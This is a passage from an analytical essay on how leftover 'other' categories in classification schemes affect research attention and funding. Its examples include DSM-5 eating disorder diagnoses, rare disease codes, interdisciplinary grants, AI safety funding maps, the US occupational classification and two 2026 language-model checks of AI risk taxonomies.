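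Some of the apparent neglect may come from how trials are counted. *Mapping the evidence for the prevention and treatment of eating disorders*, a survey of trials in young people, found none that tested treatments for EDNOS. It adds that researchers short of participants commonly admit EDNOS patients to trials for anorexia or bulimia. Few of the trials reported doing this, and those that did gave no adequate separate results for these patients. So some EDNOS patients did take part in research, but their doctors could learn little from it about treating EDNOS.

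### What the new manual changed

The fifth edition of the manual, DSM-5, came out in 2013. It loosened the definitions of anorexia and bulimia, made binge eating disorder a full diagnosis and relabelled the remaining cases "other specified" or "unspecified". In *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis*, Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015) used the records of 285 patients at a Melbourne clinic to diagnose each one under both the previous edition and the new one.

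| Diagnosis | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia nervosa | 130 (45.6%) | 195 (68.4%) |
| Bulimia nervosa | 56 (19.6%) | 58 (20.4%) |
| Residual diagnoses | 99 (34.7%) | 32 (11.2%) |

The residual group shrank by two thirds without any change in the patients. Of the 65 people reclassified as having anorexia, 49 had not met the old requirement that a woman's periods must have stopped.

The new figure is probably low because Caudle and colleagues counted some patients of normal weight as having anorexia if they had lost weight quickly or used to be heavy. Other doctors might diagnose these patients with "atypical anorexia", which stays in the residual group.

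Far fewer of the English patients would have moved out of EDNOS. When Fairburn and colleagues tried looser definitions on their own sample, almost every version left at least half the patients in EDNOS. Only a very broad definition of a binge, combined with all the other changes, brought the share down to 36.5%. The results probably differ because the clinics saw different patients. The Melbourne EDNOS patients had an average body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 17.9, compared with 22.3 in England, so many more of them were already close to anorexia.

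Testing whether a category brings support would require comparing research on the patients who gained a named diagnosis with research on those who didn't, before and after 2013. The published evidence covers only parts of this comparison. *How Different Are Threshold and Other Specified Feeding and Eating Disorders?* reports that the "other specified" group has consistently been the largest since DSM-5 introduced it, and has received much less research attention than the named disorders. This would be expected if a category brings support, but the committee had also taken out the cases that were easiest to define, and the rest may be harder to study. In *What is OSFED?*, Jenkins, Mancuso and colleagues (2021) tried to divide the remaining patients into those who mainly binged and purged and those who mainly restricted their food, but a cluster analysis did not find those groups.

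Comparing the number of papers before and after a name appears can also mislead. DSM-5 introduced "avoidant restrictive food intake disorder" for people who eat too little for reasons unrelated to weight or shape, such as a fear of choking. Doctors had often given such patients a residual diagnosis. The review *Avoidant restrictive food intake disorder* covers articles published from 2013 onwards, when the name was new. Any count of papers that use the name would start near zero, even if doctors had studied the same patients for years under other labels.

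The growth of the whole field is even weaker evidence. According to *The Incidence and Prevalence of Eating Disorders Between 1975 and 2024*, publications on eating disorders rose from 161 in 1975 to 7,152 in 2024, or about 8% a year. The article suggests the manual's longer list of disorders as one of several possible reasons, along with changes in how many people fell ill, and notes that researchers were publishing more in general.

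### Thousands of diseases without a code

Rare diseases are a harder case for the causal claim because, by definition, each affects few people. The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. In *Rare diseases in ICD11*, Aymé, Bellet and Rath (2015) compared the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases with Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. Of the 6,954 rare diseases in the database, 355 had their own code and 162 matched a specific set of codes. The other 6,437, or about 93%, shared codes with other diseases or had no proper match.

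Aymé and colleagues, who work at Orphanet, wrote that the lack of specific codes for rare diseases keeps planners from seeing how important the diseases are and prevents clinical research. They did not test this by comparing coded diseases with uncoded ones that are similarly common and severe. The first claim is plausible. *Pareto-principle in rare disease education* notes that without specific codes it is hard to find out how many people have a disease or what it costs society. The second is less certain, because drug companies have an obvious reason to neglect an illness with 200 patients whether or not it has a code.

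Governments have supported these diseases without waiting for codes. The European definition comes from a 1999 regulation on medicines for rare diseases, one of several laws around the world that reward companies for developing treatments. A disease qualifies because few people have it, whether or not it has its own code. About 30 million people in Europe have a rare disease, and as a group they are too numerous to ignore. The category "rare disease" covers thousands of unrelated illnesses, and it attracted laws and money that few of them could have attracted alone.

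ICD-11, the next edition of the classification, makes the before-and-after comparison possible. By October 2014, 5,400 rare diseases had identifiers in its draft, about ten times as many as had specific codes before. A researcher could track studies and new treatments for those diseases and for the roughly 1,500 still missing. The test would be imperfect, because Orphanet builds its list from published medical literature, and the best-studied diseases may well have been the easiest to add. An identifier also doesn't guarantee that a disease will appear in the statistics, because ICD-11 has up to seven levels of detail and international comparisons were to use only the top three.

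### Proposals and companies that fit badly

Work can also get less support because it fits several categories at once. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years, including unsuccessful ones. Applicants had to label each proposal with at least one of 1,238 field codes and give the percentage of the work that belonged to each.

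From these labels Bromham and colleagues calculated a score between 0 and 1, using a formula that biologists developed for measuring the diversity of species. A proposal in a single field scores 0. The score rises as the work is more evenly split and as the fields lie further apart, so a project shared by biologists and artists scores higher than one shared by biochemists and geneticists. If *p* is the chance of success, the fitted relationship is

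ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.355 − 0.403 × score

A proposal in a single field had an estimated 20.5% chance of funding, compared with 14.7% for one with the maximum score for mixing fields, a difference of about six grants per hundred proposals. The pattern held in nearly all fields, even after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the main field, the number of codes and the type of university. They had no independent measure of quality and did not determine the cause. Reviewers may have lacked the expertise to judge every part of a mixed proposal, or the mixed proposals may have been less focused and, on average, worse.

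Even if reviewers were unfair, the study provides little evidence about work that no code describes, because these proposals had several categories and fit them awkwardly.

Ye Sun and colleagues later studied grants from British research councils and found that researchers who moved between disciplines eventually won more money than similar specialists. Both results can be true, because the earlier one concerns individual proposals and this one concerns careers. Someone who knows several fields may find more programmes to apply to, which could offset a lower success rate. Three proposals with a 14.7% chance each yield 0.44 grants on average, slightly more than the 0.41 from two proposals with a 20.5% chance each. The British data cover only awarded grants, so they leave out researchers who crossed disciplines and never won one.

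In *The categorical imperative*, the sociologist Zuckerman (1999) found an apparently similar penalty on the stock market. Investors rely on securities analysts, who usually specialise in an industry. Suppose a company makes tractors and breakfast cereal, but only food analysts follow it. Zuckerman argued that such a gap reflects confusion about what the company is, and that confused investors will pay less for its shares. Among American companies from 1985 to 1994, share prices were lower to the extent that specialists in a company's industries did not cover it.

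This result has not held up well. In *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, Goldfarb and Yan (2021) could not reproduce two of the original study's three sets of results. Zuckerman shared data with them, and they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between databases of analysts. The results were also not robust when they reran the test under many other reasonable assumptions and for a later period. They concluded that companies had too little evidence to justify courting specialist analysts. The penalty may still exist, but Zuckerman's study is no longer good evidence for it, and it concerned share prices, which are very different from research grants.

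### Money in the miscellaneous section

AI safety offers a small test. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 for many of its entries, along with rough staff numbers. If work without its own category tends to get less funding, the entries in the review's "Miscellaneous" section should have less money than the others.

| Entry | Section | Announced funding | FTEs | Funding per FTE |
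|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | Miscellaneous | $10,260,827 | 25 | $410,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Miscellaneous | $9,800,854 | 10–50 | $196,000–$980,000 |
| Apollo Research | Miscellaneous | $4,885,349 | 10–50 | $98,000–$489,000 |
| Apart Research | Miscellaneous | $643,500 | 1–10 | $64,000–$644,000 |
| AI control | Control the thing | $6,398,000 | 9 | $711,000 |
| EleutherAI's interpretability work | Understand existing models | $2,642,273 | 6 | $440,000 |
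| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | $123,000 | 3 | $41,000 |
| Alex Altair's agent foundations group | Theory | $60,000 | 2 | $30,000 |

Entries under "Miscellaneous" have more money than those in the named sections. The median is $10 million for the nine "Miscellaneous" entries with a sum listed, and about $540,000 for the sixteen in the named sections. Four of the nine are unusual: the AI company Anthropic, the British and American government institutes, and a grant programme of the US National Science Foundation. Without those four, the "Miscellaneous" median is still $4.9 million.

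Much of the difference comes from size. FAR AI, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems harder to exploit, had 171 times as much announced funding as Altair's group, but only about 14 times as much per person. The control agenda, which had its own heading, had more funding per person than FAR AI. The type of work can't explain all of the difference either, since another theory group, the Alignment Research Center, had $1.7 million for at most ten people.

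Missing figures probably also make the named sections look less well funded than they were. Many entries are marked "N/A", which means that the reviewers found no public figure. One of these is Google DeepMind's safety team, which did have funding. For the heading on evaluations, the reviewers could only guess at "tens of millions", so the median excludes it.

The miscellaneous section could not have affected this funding, because donors had announced nearly all of it before the review came out in December 2024. If anything, the money may have helped to put organisations in that section. A group with $10 million can hire people for several lines of research, and then it no longer fits under any one heading, whereas Altair had only two people and could pursue only one line.

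So being in this map's leftover section did not mean having little funding. But the section held well-known organisations that did too many things to classify, and a funder could find any of them by name, so the test has little bearing on work that people find hard to describe at all. It can't be repeated with the next edition because, according to *Methodology*, the reviewers stopped collecting funding figures in 2025. Those figures would have allowed a before-and-after comparison for the design consultancy that moved out of "Miscellaneous" that year, though the firm paid for its safety work itself.

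### What funders put on their own lists

A map can affect funding only if funders use it. The 2024 reviewers hoped to help funders see what had already received money, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, partly funded the review. That shows that a funder thought the map worth having, but not that the funder ever turned down work because it had no category. Funders' influence on the maps is clearer, since the 2025 reviewers include funders' calls for proposals in their list of related taxonomies.

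Funders also write their own lists, which directly affect funding decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, which its staff chose with the help of technical advisers. The funder expected to support some work outside these areas but gave priority to work within them. It also acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew, and did not claim these were the most important. A researcher with an unfamiliar idea was therefore at a disadvantage, even if the idea was good.

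The 21 areas form five clusters. The last, "Alternative approaches to mitigating AI risks", is for areas outside the scope of the other four, so it works as a residual category in spite of its name. It has two areas: conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and three as facing a high bar. Both areas in the leftover cluster are among the three, and the funder encouraged applicants with a choice to avoid them. If it had handed out the three marks at random, the chance that both leftover areas would get one is

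19 / 1,330 ≈ 1.4%

because 1,330 different sets of three areas are possible and 19 of them include both.

This is the closest match in the AI safety evidence between being placed in a leftover group and getting low priority, but the placement may not have caused the low priority. The same staff grouped the research areas and set the bar for each. They describe reasoning about the risks of advanced AI as extremely challenging, and they may have demanded more of conceptual proposals because good ones are rare or hard to recognise. Conceptual research also had its own entry in the call, with a name and a description, from which theorists could learn both where to apply and that they would probably fail.

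Other calls differ in how they treat unlisted work. In one, Coefficient Giving names its main subject areas and will consider only "exceptional" proposals outside them. The Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs with governments, companies and charities, is more open. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI arranges its questions by academic discipline and invites projects that serve its goals "even if they aren't focused on a problem outlined below". It adds that some areas have longer descriptions largely because its staff and collaborators have concentrated on them so far. It also refers applicants who need ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The project's assessment criteria still slightly favour listed work, since UK AISI "particularly" welcomes proposals in its priority areas.

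Neglect can even attract funding. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. For a funder like this, a sparse or missing category in someone else's classification is a reason to look more closely. But the funder has to know the work exists, and it can't learn that from a classification that omits the work.

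It is unclear how unlisted proposals fared. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. The winners come from fields as varied as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, which suggests that the reviewers did not insist on conventional AI safety work. But the announcement does not separate applications or winners inside the priority areas from those outside them. Open Philanthropy wrote its call before making any decisions, so it has no results to compare.

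Success rates alone can't show whether unlisted work gets less support, because a list also affects who applies. Suppose 100 researchers work on listed topics and 100 equally good ones work on unlisted topics. Everyone in the first group applies, but 70 people in the second read the list and decide not to. If the funder accepts 10% of the proposals from each group, its success rates will look fair, even though it will have funded ten researchers with listed topics and only three with unlisted ones.

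## What can a map's maker do about the leftovers?

In the last chapter of *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star give designers of classifications three pieces of advice. Designers should balance the needs of the different groups that will use a scheme, and leave some terms loose enough for each group to use in its own way. They should keep the voices of the classifiers and the people affected "retrievable", so that later users can find out who wanted a category and why. They should also pay attention to what and whom a scheme excludes, and above all to who decides what counts as "other". Bowker and Star add that "the only good classification is a living classification", meaning one that people can still rearrange as they learn more.

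The advice includes no procedure or estimate of the effort involved, and parts of it conflict. A loose heading such as "evaluations" lets engineers and social scientists share a map, but they may count different works under it. Changing the map whenever someone gives a good reason may make it fairer, but it also makes the map harder to compare with last year's version.

Deleting "other" without changing anything else doesn't help, because its contents will probably end up under a broader heading or a wrong one. Rajan's *An Other Subject*, a student poster on classification, describes four ways to handle an item that fits nowhere: use a broader term, give it a false name, put it under "other", or deliberately leave it undefined. Rajan considers false names especially bad for searching, because someone who looks under the right name will never find the item.

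### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the size and contents of the leftover category, though this takes some space and a large number may embarrass the mapmaker. People in the category may welcome it even if they don't get a class of their own. A committee of American federal agencies, revising the country's Standard Occupational Classification for 2018, proposed naming art therapists as an example under "Therapists, All Other". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses*, 235 submissions supported this. The committee also dropped the word "residual" from its rule about such classes and added that the workers in them "may perform a distinct set of work activities".

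Recording why each work was left over takes longer. The usual reasons are a missing class (NEC), too little detail (NOS) and several classes that fit. At ten minutes each, thirty works would take five hours. A second person should independently assign reasons to some of them, because the reasons are of little use if two careful readers often disagree about them.

A map's maker can give more than one label to works that belong in several places. The American occupation list gives each job only one code, so a worker who fits two occupations is put in the one that requires more skill or, if they are equal, the one that takes up more of the worker's time. A research map doesn't need such a rule, because it can count works and labels separately. However, the shares under the headings then add up to more than 100%, and a broad label may apply to almost everything. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe,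 Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI and allowed several labels per post. The model applied "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction" to 45% of them, partly because people who complain about something else are usually frustrated too.

A map's maker can state what the map excludes in a few lines, ideally with a pointer to another map that covers the excluded work. It is harder to apply the rule to borderline cases and defend it when readers object.

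A mapmaker can also ask the people in the leftover category what they would call their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Input Requested by the SOC Policy Committee* asks anyone who proposes a new occupation what the workers do and which duties all its jobs share. A mapmaker could ask researchers the same questions, and which heading they would look under first.

Consultation brings in a lot of correspondence, much of it from people with a stake in the result. In its second round of consultation the American committee received more than 6,300 comments, and 4,466 of them concerned police, fire and ambulance dispatchers. The dispatchers already had a class, but they wanted, among other things, a different title, a place among the protective services, and "recognition, respect, and acknowledgment of their importance". Other people may not want a heading at all. Rajan mentions electronic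 musicians who find genre labels confining, and the Iowa nurses had practical reasons for leaving parts of their work undescribed.

Finally, a mapmaker can decide in advance how large a group must be, or how fast it must grow, to get its own class. The rule might require five similar works, or three if there was only one the year before. This makes it harder to favour friends or famous laboratories, though any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and somebody still has to judge which works are similar. A lower threshold for removing a class keeps a heading from coming and going each year as its group moves between four works and five. A size rule also needs an exception for Star's plague case. If a single paper reports a new danger, the mapmaker should draw attention to it without waiting for four more.

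### A hypothetical map with thirty leftovers

Suppose a map has 200 works and 30 of them, or 15%, are under "other". The mapmaker reads the 30 and sorts them by the reason each was put there.

| Reason | Works | What the mapmaker does | Works that leave | Works that stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little detail (NOS) | 6 | Reads the full text or writes to the author | 4 | 2 |
| Several homes | 9 | Gives each work two labels | 9 | 0 |
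| No class exists (NEC) | 15 | Groups similar works and applies the rule of five | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | | 19 | 11 |

The 15 works without a class consist of six on research software, four on training programmes, two on the history of the field and three that resemble nothing else. Only research software reaches the threshold of five. The new remainder is

30 − 4 − 9 − 6 = 11

or 5.5% of the map. Of the 19 works that left, 13 went to headings that already existed. If the mapmaker had only added the class for research software, 24 works would have stayed under "other", so sorting by reason did more than the new heading.

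Nine of the 200 works now have two labels, so there are 209 labels and the shares add up to 104.5%. The mapmaker can publish both totals or count each of the nine as half a work under each heading. A note should also explain that the drop from 15% to 5.5% does not reflect a change in the field. Anyone comparing this edition with the previous one should have the old works sorted under both schemes, as Caudle and colleagues did with their patients' diagnoses.

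### When classes become too small

The mapmaker could shrink the remainder further by lowering the threshold.

| Smallest group that gets a class | New classes | Works left in "other" | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 works | 1 | 11 | 5.5% |
| 4 works | 2 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2 works | 3 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1 work | 6 | 2 | 1% |

The last row looks best if the aim is a small "other", but three of its six new classes hold one work each and a fourth holds two. Readers can't compare such classes with one another or follow them over time. Suppose that works on a subject appear at random, at a steady average of *n* a year. The chance that none appear in a given year is

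e⁻ⁿ

which is about 37% for a class that averages one work, 14% for two and 0.7% for five. A reader who saw the one-work class empty next year might conclude that researchers had lost interest, though nothing had changed. Five is enough to keep a class from vanishing by chance, but not enough to measure growth. The typical random swing is the square root of *n*, so a class that averages five works will often move by two in either direction, or about 45%.

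More classes also mean more boundaries to draw. A map with ten named headings has 45 pairs of headings that somebody might hesitate between. Adding six more headings raises that to 120.

The American government's wage survey combines some classes that the official occupation list keeps apart. Starting with its May 2017 estimates, it replaced 21 detailed occupations with ten combined ones, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Upcoming occupational and industry aggregations in the May 2017 Occupational Employment Statistics*. One of the 21 was the leftover class for mathematical occupations, which was about to lose some of its members. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021) later said it still combined some occupations because of data quality.

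### How data scientists got a class

The Office of Management and Budget's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) Policy Committee's Recommendations for the 2018 SOC* (2016) proposed "Data Scientists" as a new occupation. An official crosswalk, a table that matches old classes to new ones, shows where data scientists had been classified before. In the version published by WisConomy (2021), Wisconsin's labour-market website, "Data Scientists" and "Mathematical Science Occupations, All Other" in the 2018 list together correspond to "Mathematical Technicians" and the same "All Other" class in the 2010 list. But the crosswalk would not show it if a clerk had coded a data scientist as a statistician.

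The same revision that took data scientists out of the leftover class, "Mathematical Science Occupations, All Other," also merged mathematical technicians into it. One commenter had wanted to combine the technicians with statistical assistants, but the committee thought that the two did different work.

Unlike the Australian rule, which is based on size, the American rule gives an occupation its own class only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and publish data on it. In the first round of comments, four submissions asked for a class for acupuncturists and four asked for a class for denturists, who make and fit dentures. Both groups were in another leftover class, the one for health practitioners. The committee accepted acupuncturists because, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, their work was distinct enough for reliable data. It refused denturists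 on grounds of "collectability", and kept to that decision after another 19 submissions in the second round.

A mapmaker can apply a similar test by asking two people to sort the same works using only the proposed definition. If they choose different works for the new class, the class isn't ready, however many works it would hold. The committee dropped one of its own proposals, "Sustainability Analysts", for a related reason. Commenters feared that it was too broad, and the committee found that much of the work overlapped with existing occupations.

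A new class can take years to appear in the figures. The government asked for proposals in May 2014, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017) announced the final decision in November 2017. The wage survey then used a mix of old and new classes, which still combined data scientists with "All Other" in one figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said it planned to publish most of the new occupations separately starting with the May 2021 estimates, seven years after the call for proposals.

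Even then, some statistics may not have listed data scientists separately. A list of census occupation codes on Unionstats has no line for them, but its code for "Other mathematical science occupations" seems to include them. So a group can have its own category in one set of figures and still be among the leftovers in another.

### Two checks from October 2026

A mapmaker can look for missing headings by having a language model sort the material without seeing the existing headings. In October 2026, two research teams published checks of this kind on lists of risks and harms from AI. The method would also work on a list of research.

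Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, studied what British listed companies write about AI in their annual reports. They had drawn up ten categories of risk, with no "other" category. To test the list, they gave a model 100 passages about AI risk and let it invent its own labels. The model's output was malformed for four passages, and the remaining 96 produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk". With more labels than passages, nobody could follow trends, so Jaworski and Sutton merged the labels by hand into eight themes. Six matched categories on their list, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing ones. The researchers found no group of labels that suggested a missing category.

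This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. If a theme makes up a share *p* of all such passages, the chance that 96 random ones include none of it is

(1 − p)⁹⁶

which is 38% for a theme with a 1% share and 5% for one with a 3% share. The true chances are probably higher, because the passages came from only 15 companies and each company tends to repeat itself. They were also passages that already counted as AI risks and had passed a keyword filter. A company that described a danger in other words would not have been in the sample.

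The merging is a bigger problem. Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge that four of the ten categories did not emerge as themes. One of these was "Operational/Technical", which covers failures such as wrong outputs. In their main analysis, they find that risk in 24.2% of all reports from 2025, more than half of the 41.2% that mention any AI risk. A risk this common should have appeared many times in 96 passages. Either the sample was unusual or the labels for this risk were merged into other themes, and a category missing from the list could have been lost the same way.

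The test also doesn't show whether people can apply the ten categories consistently. Jaworski and Sutton compared the categories the model chose with those a human annotator chose, and the average overlap was 0.33, where 1 means identical sets of labels. They attribute much of the gap to extra labels from the model, many of them valid.

Rowe and colleagues started from the public's complaints instead. Their model extracted short descriptions of harms from the 575,000 Reddit posts, merged them into about 43,000, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Two researchers then compared the result with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts had compiled.

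| Coverage by the Reddit scheme | Expert subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | Fraud and scams; false information; overreliance on AI |
| Partial | 8 | Cyberattacks and weapons; AI pursuing its own goals |
| None | 3 | Concentration of power; environmental harm; AI welfare and rights |

The Reddit scheme also included harms that the expert one lacked, such as grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion, and the extra work employees face when managers adopt AI tools too early. It also divided privacy violations into four kinds, including the use of people's data for training without consent. The model fees for the whole project came to about $3,500, so even a small organisation could afford a check like this.

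Rowe and colleagues looked for the three missing subjects on Reddit and found some posts, but too few for the subjects to be included. Ranking descriptions by frequency and keeping fewer than half of them excluded rare subjects, as size rules usually do. The gaps were also concentrated in the expert scheme's six subdomains on the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. The Reddit scheme fully covered only one of these, compared with 12 of the other 18. People post about what has happened to them or what they fear, and seldom about harms that they can't see or that no system has yet caused, which are the subject of much AI safety research.

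Rowe and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Any comparison of two schemes can reveal only what at least one of them includes, so this one would miss any harm that neither the experts nor the Reddit users named.

Neither method finds uncollected work, because a model can only label what it is given. To estimate how much a map has missed, its maker needs a second list compiled in a different way, such as a funder's grants or a workshop's programme. If the mapmaker picks 50 works at random from that list, all within the map's scope, and ten are not on the map, the search has missed roughly 20% of the kind of work the second list records. The mapmaker could not use a list of grants to estimate how much unfunded work is missing.
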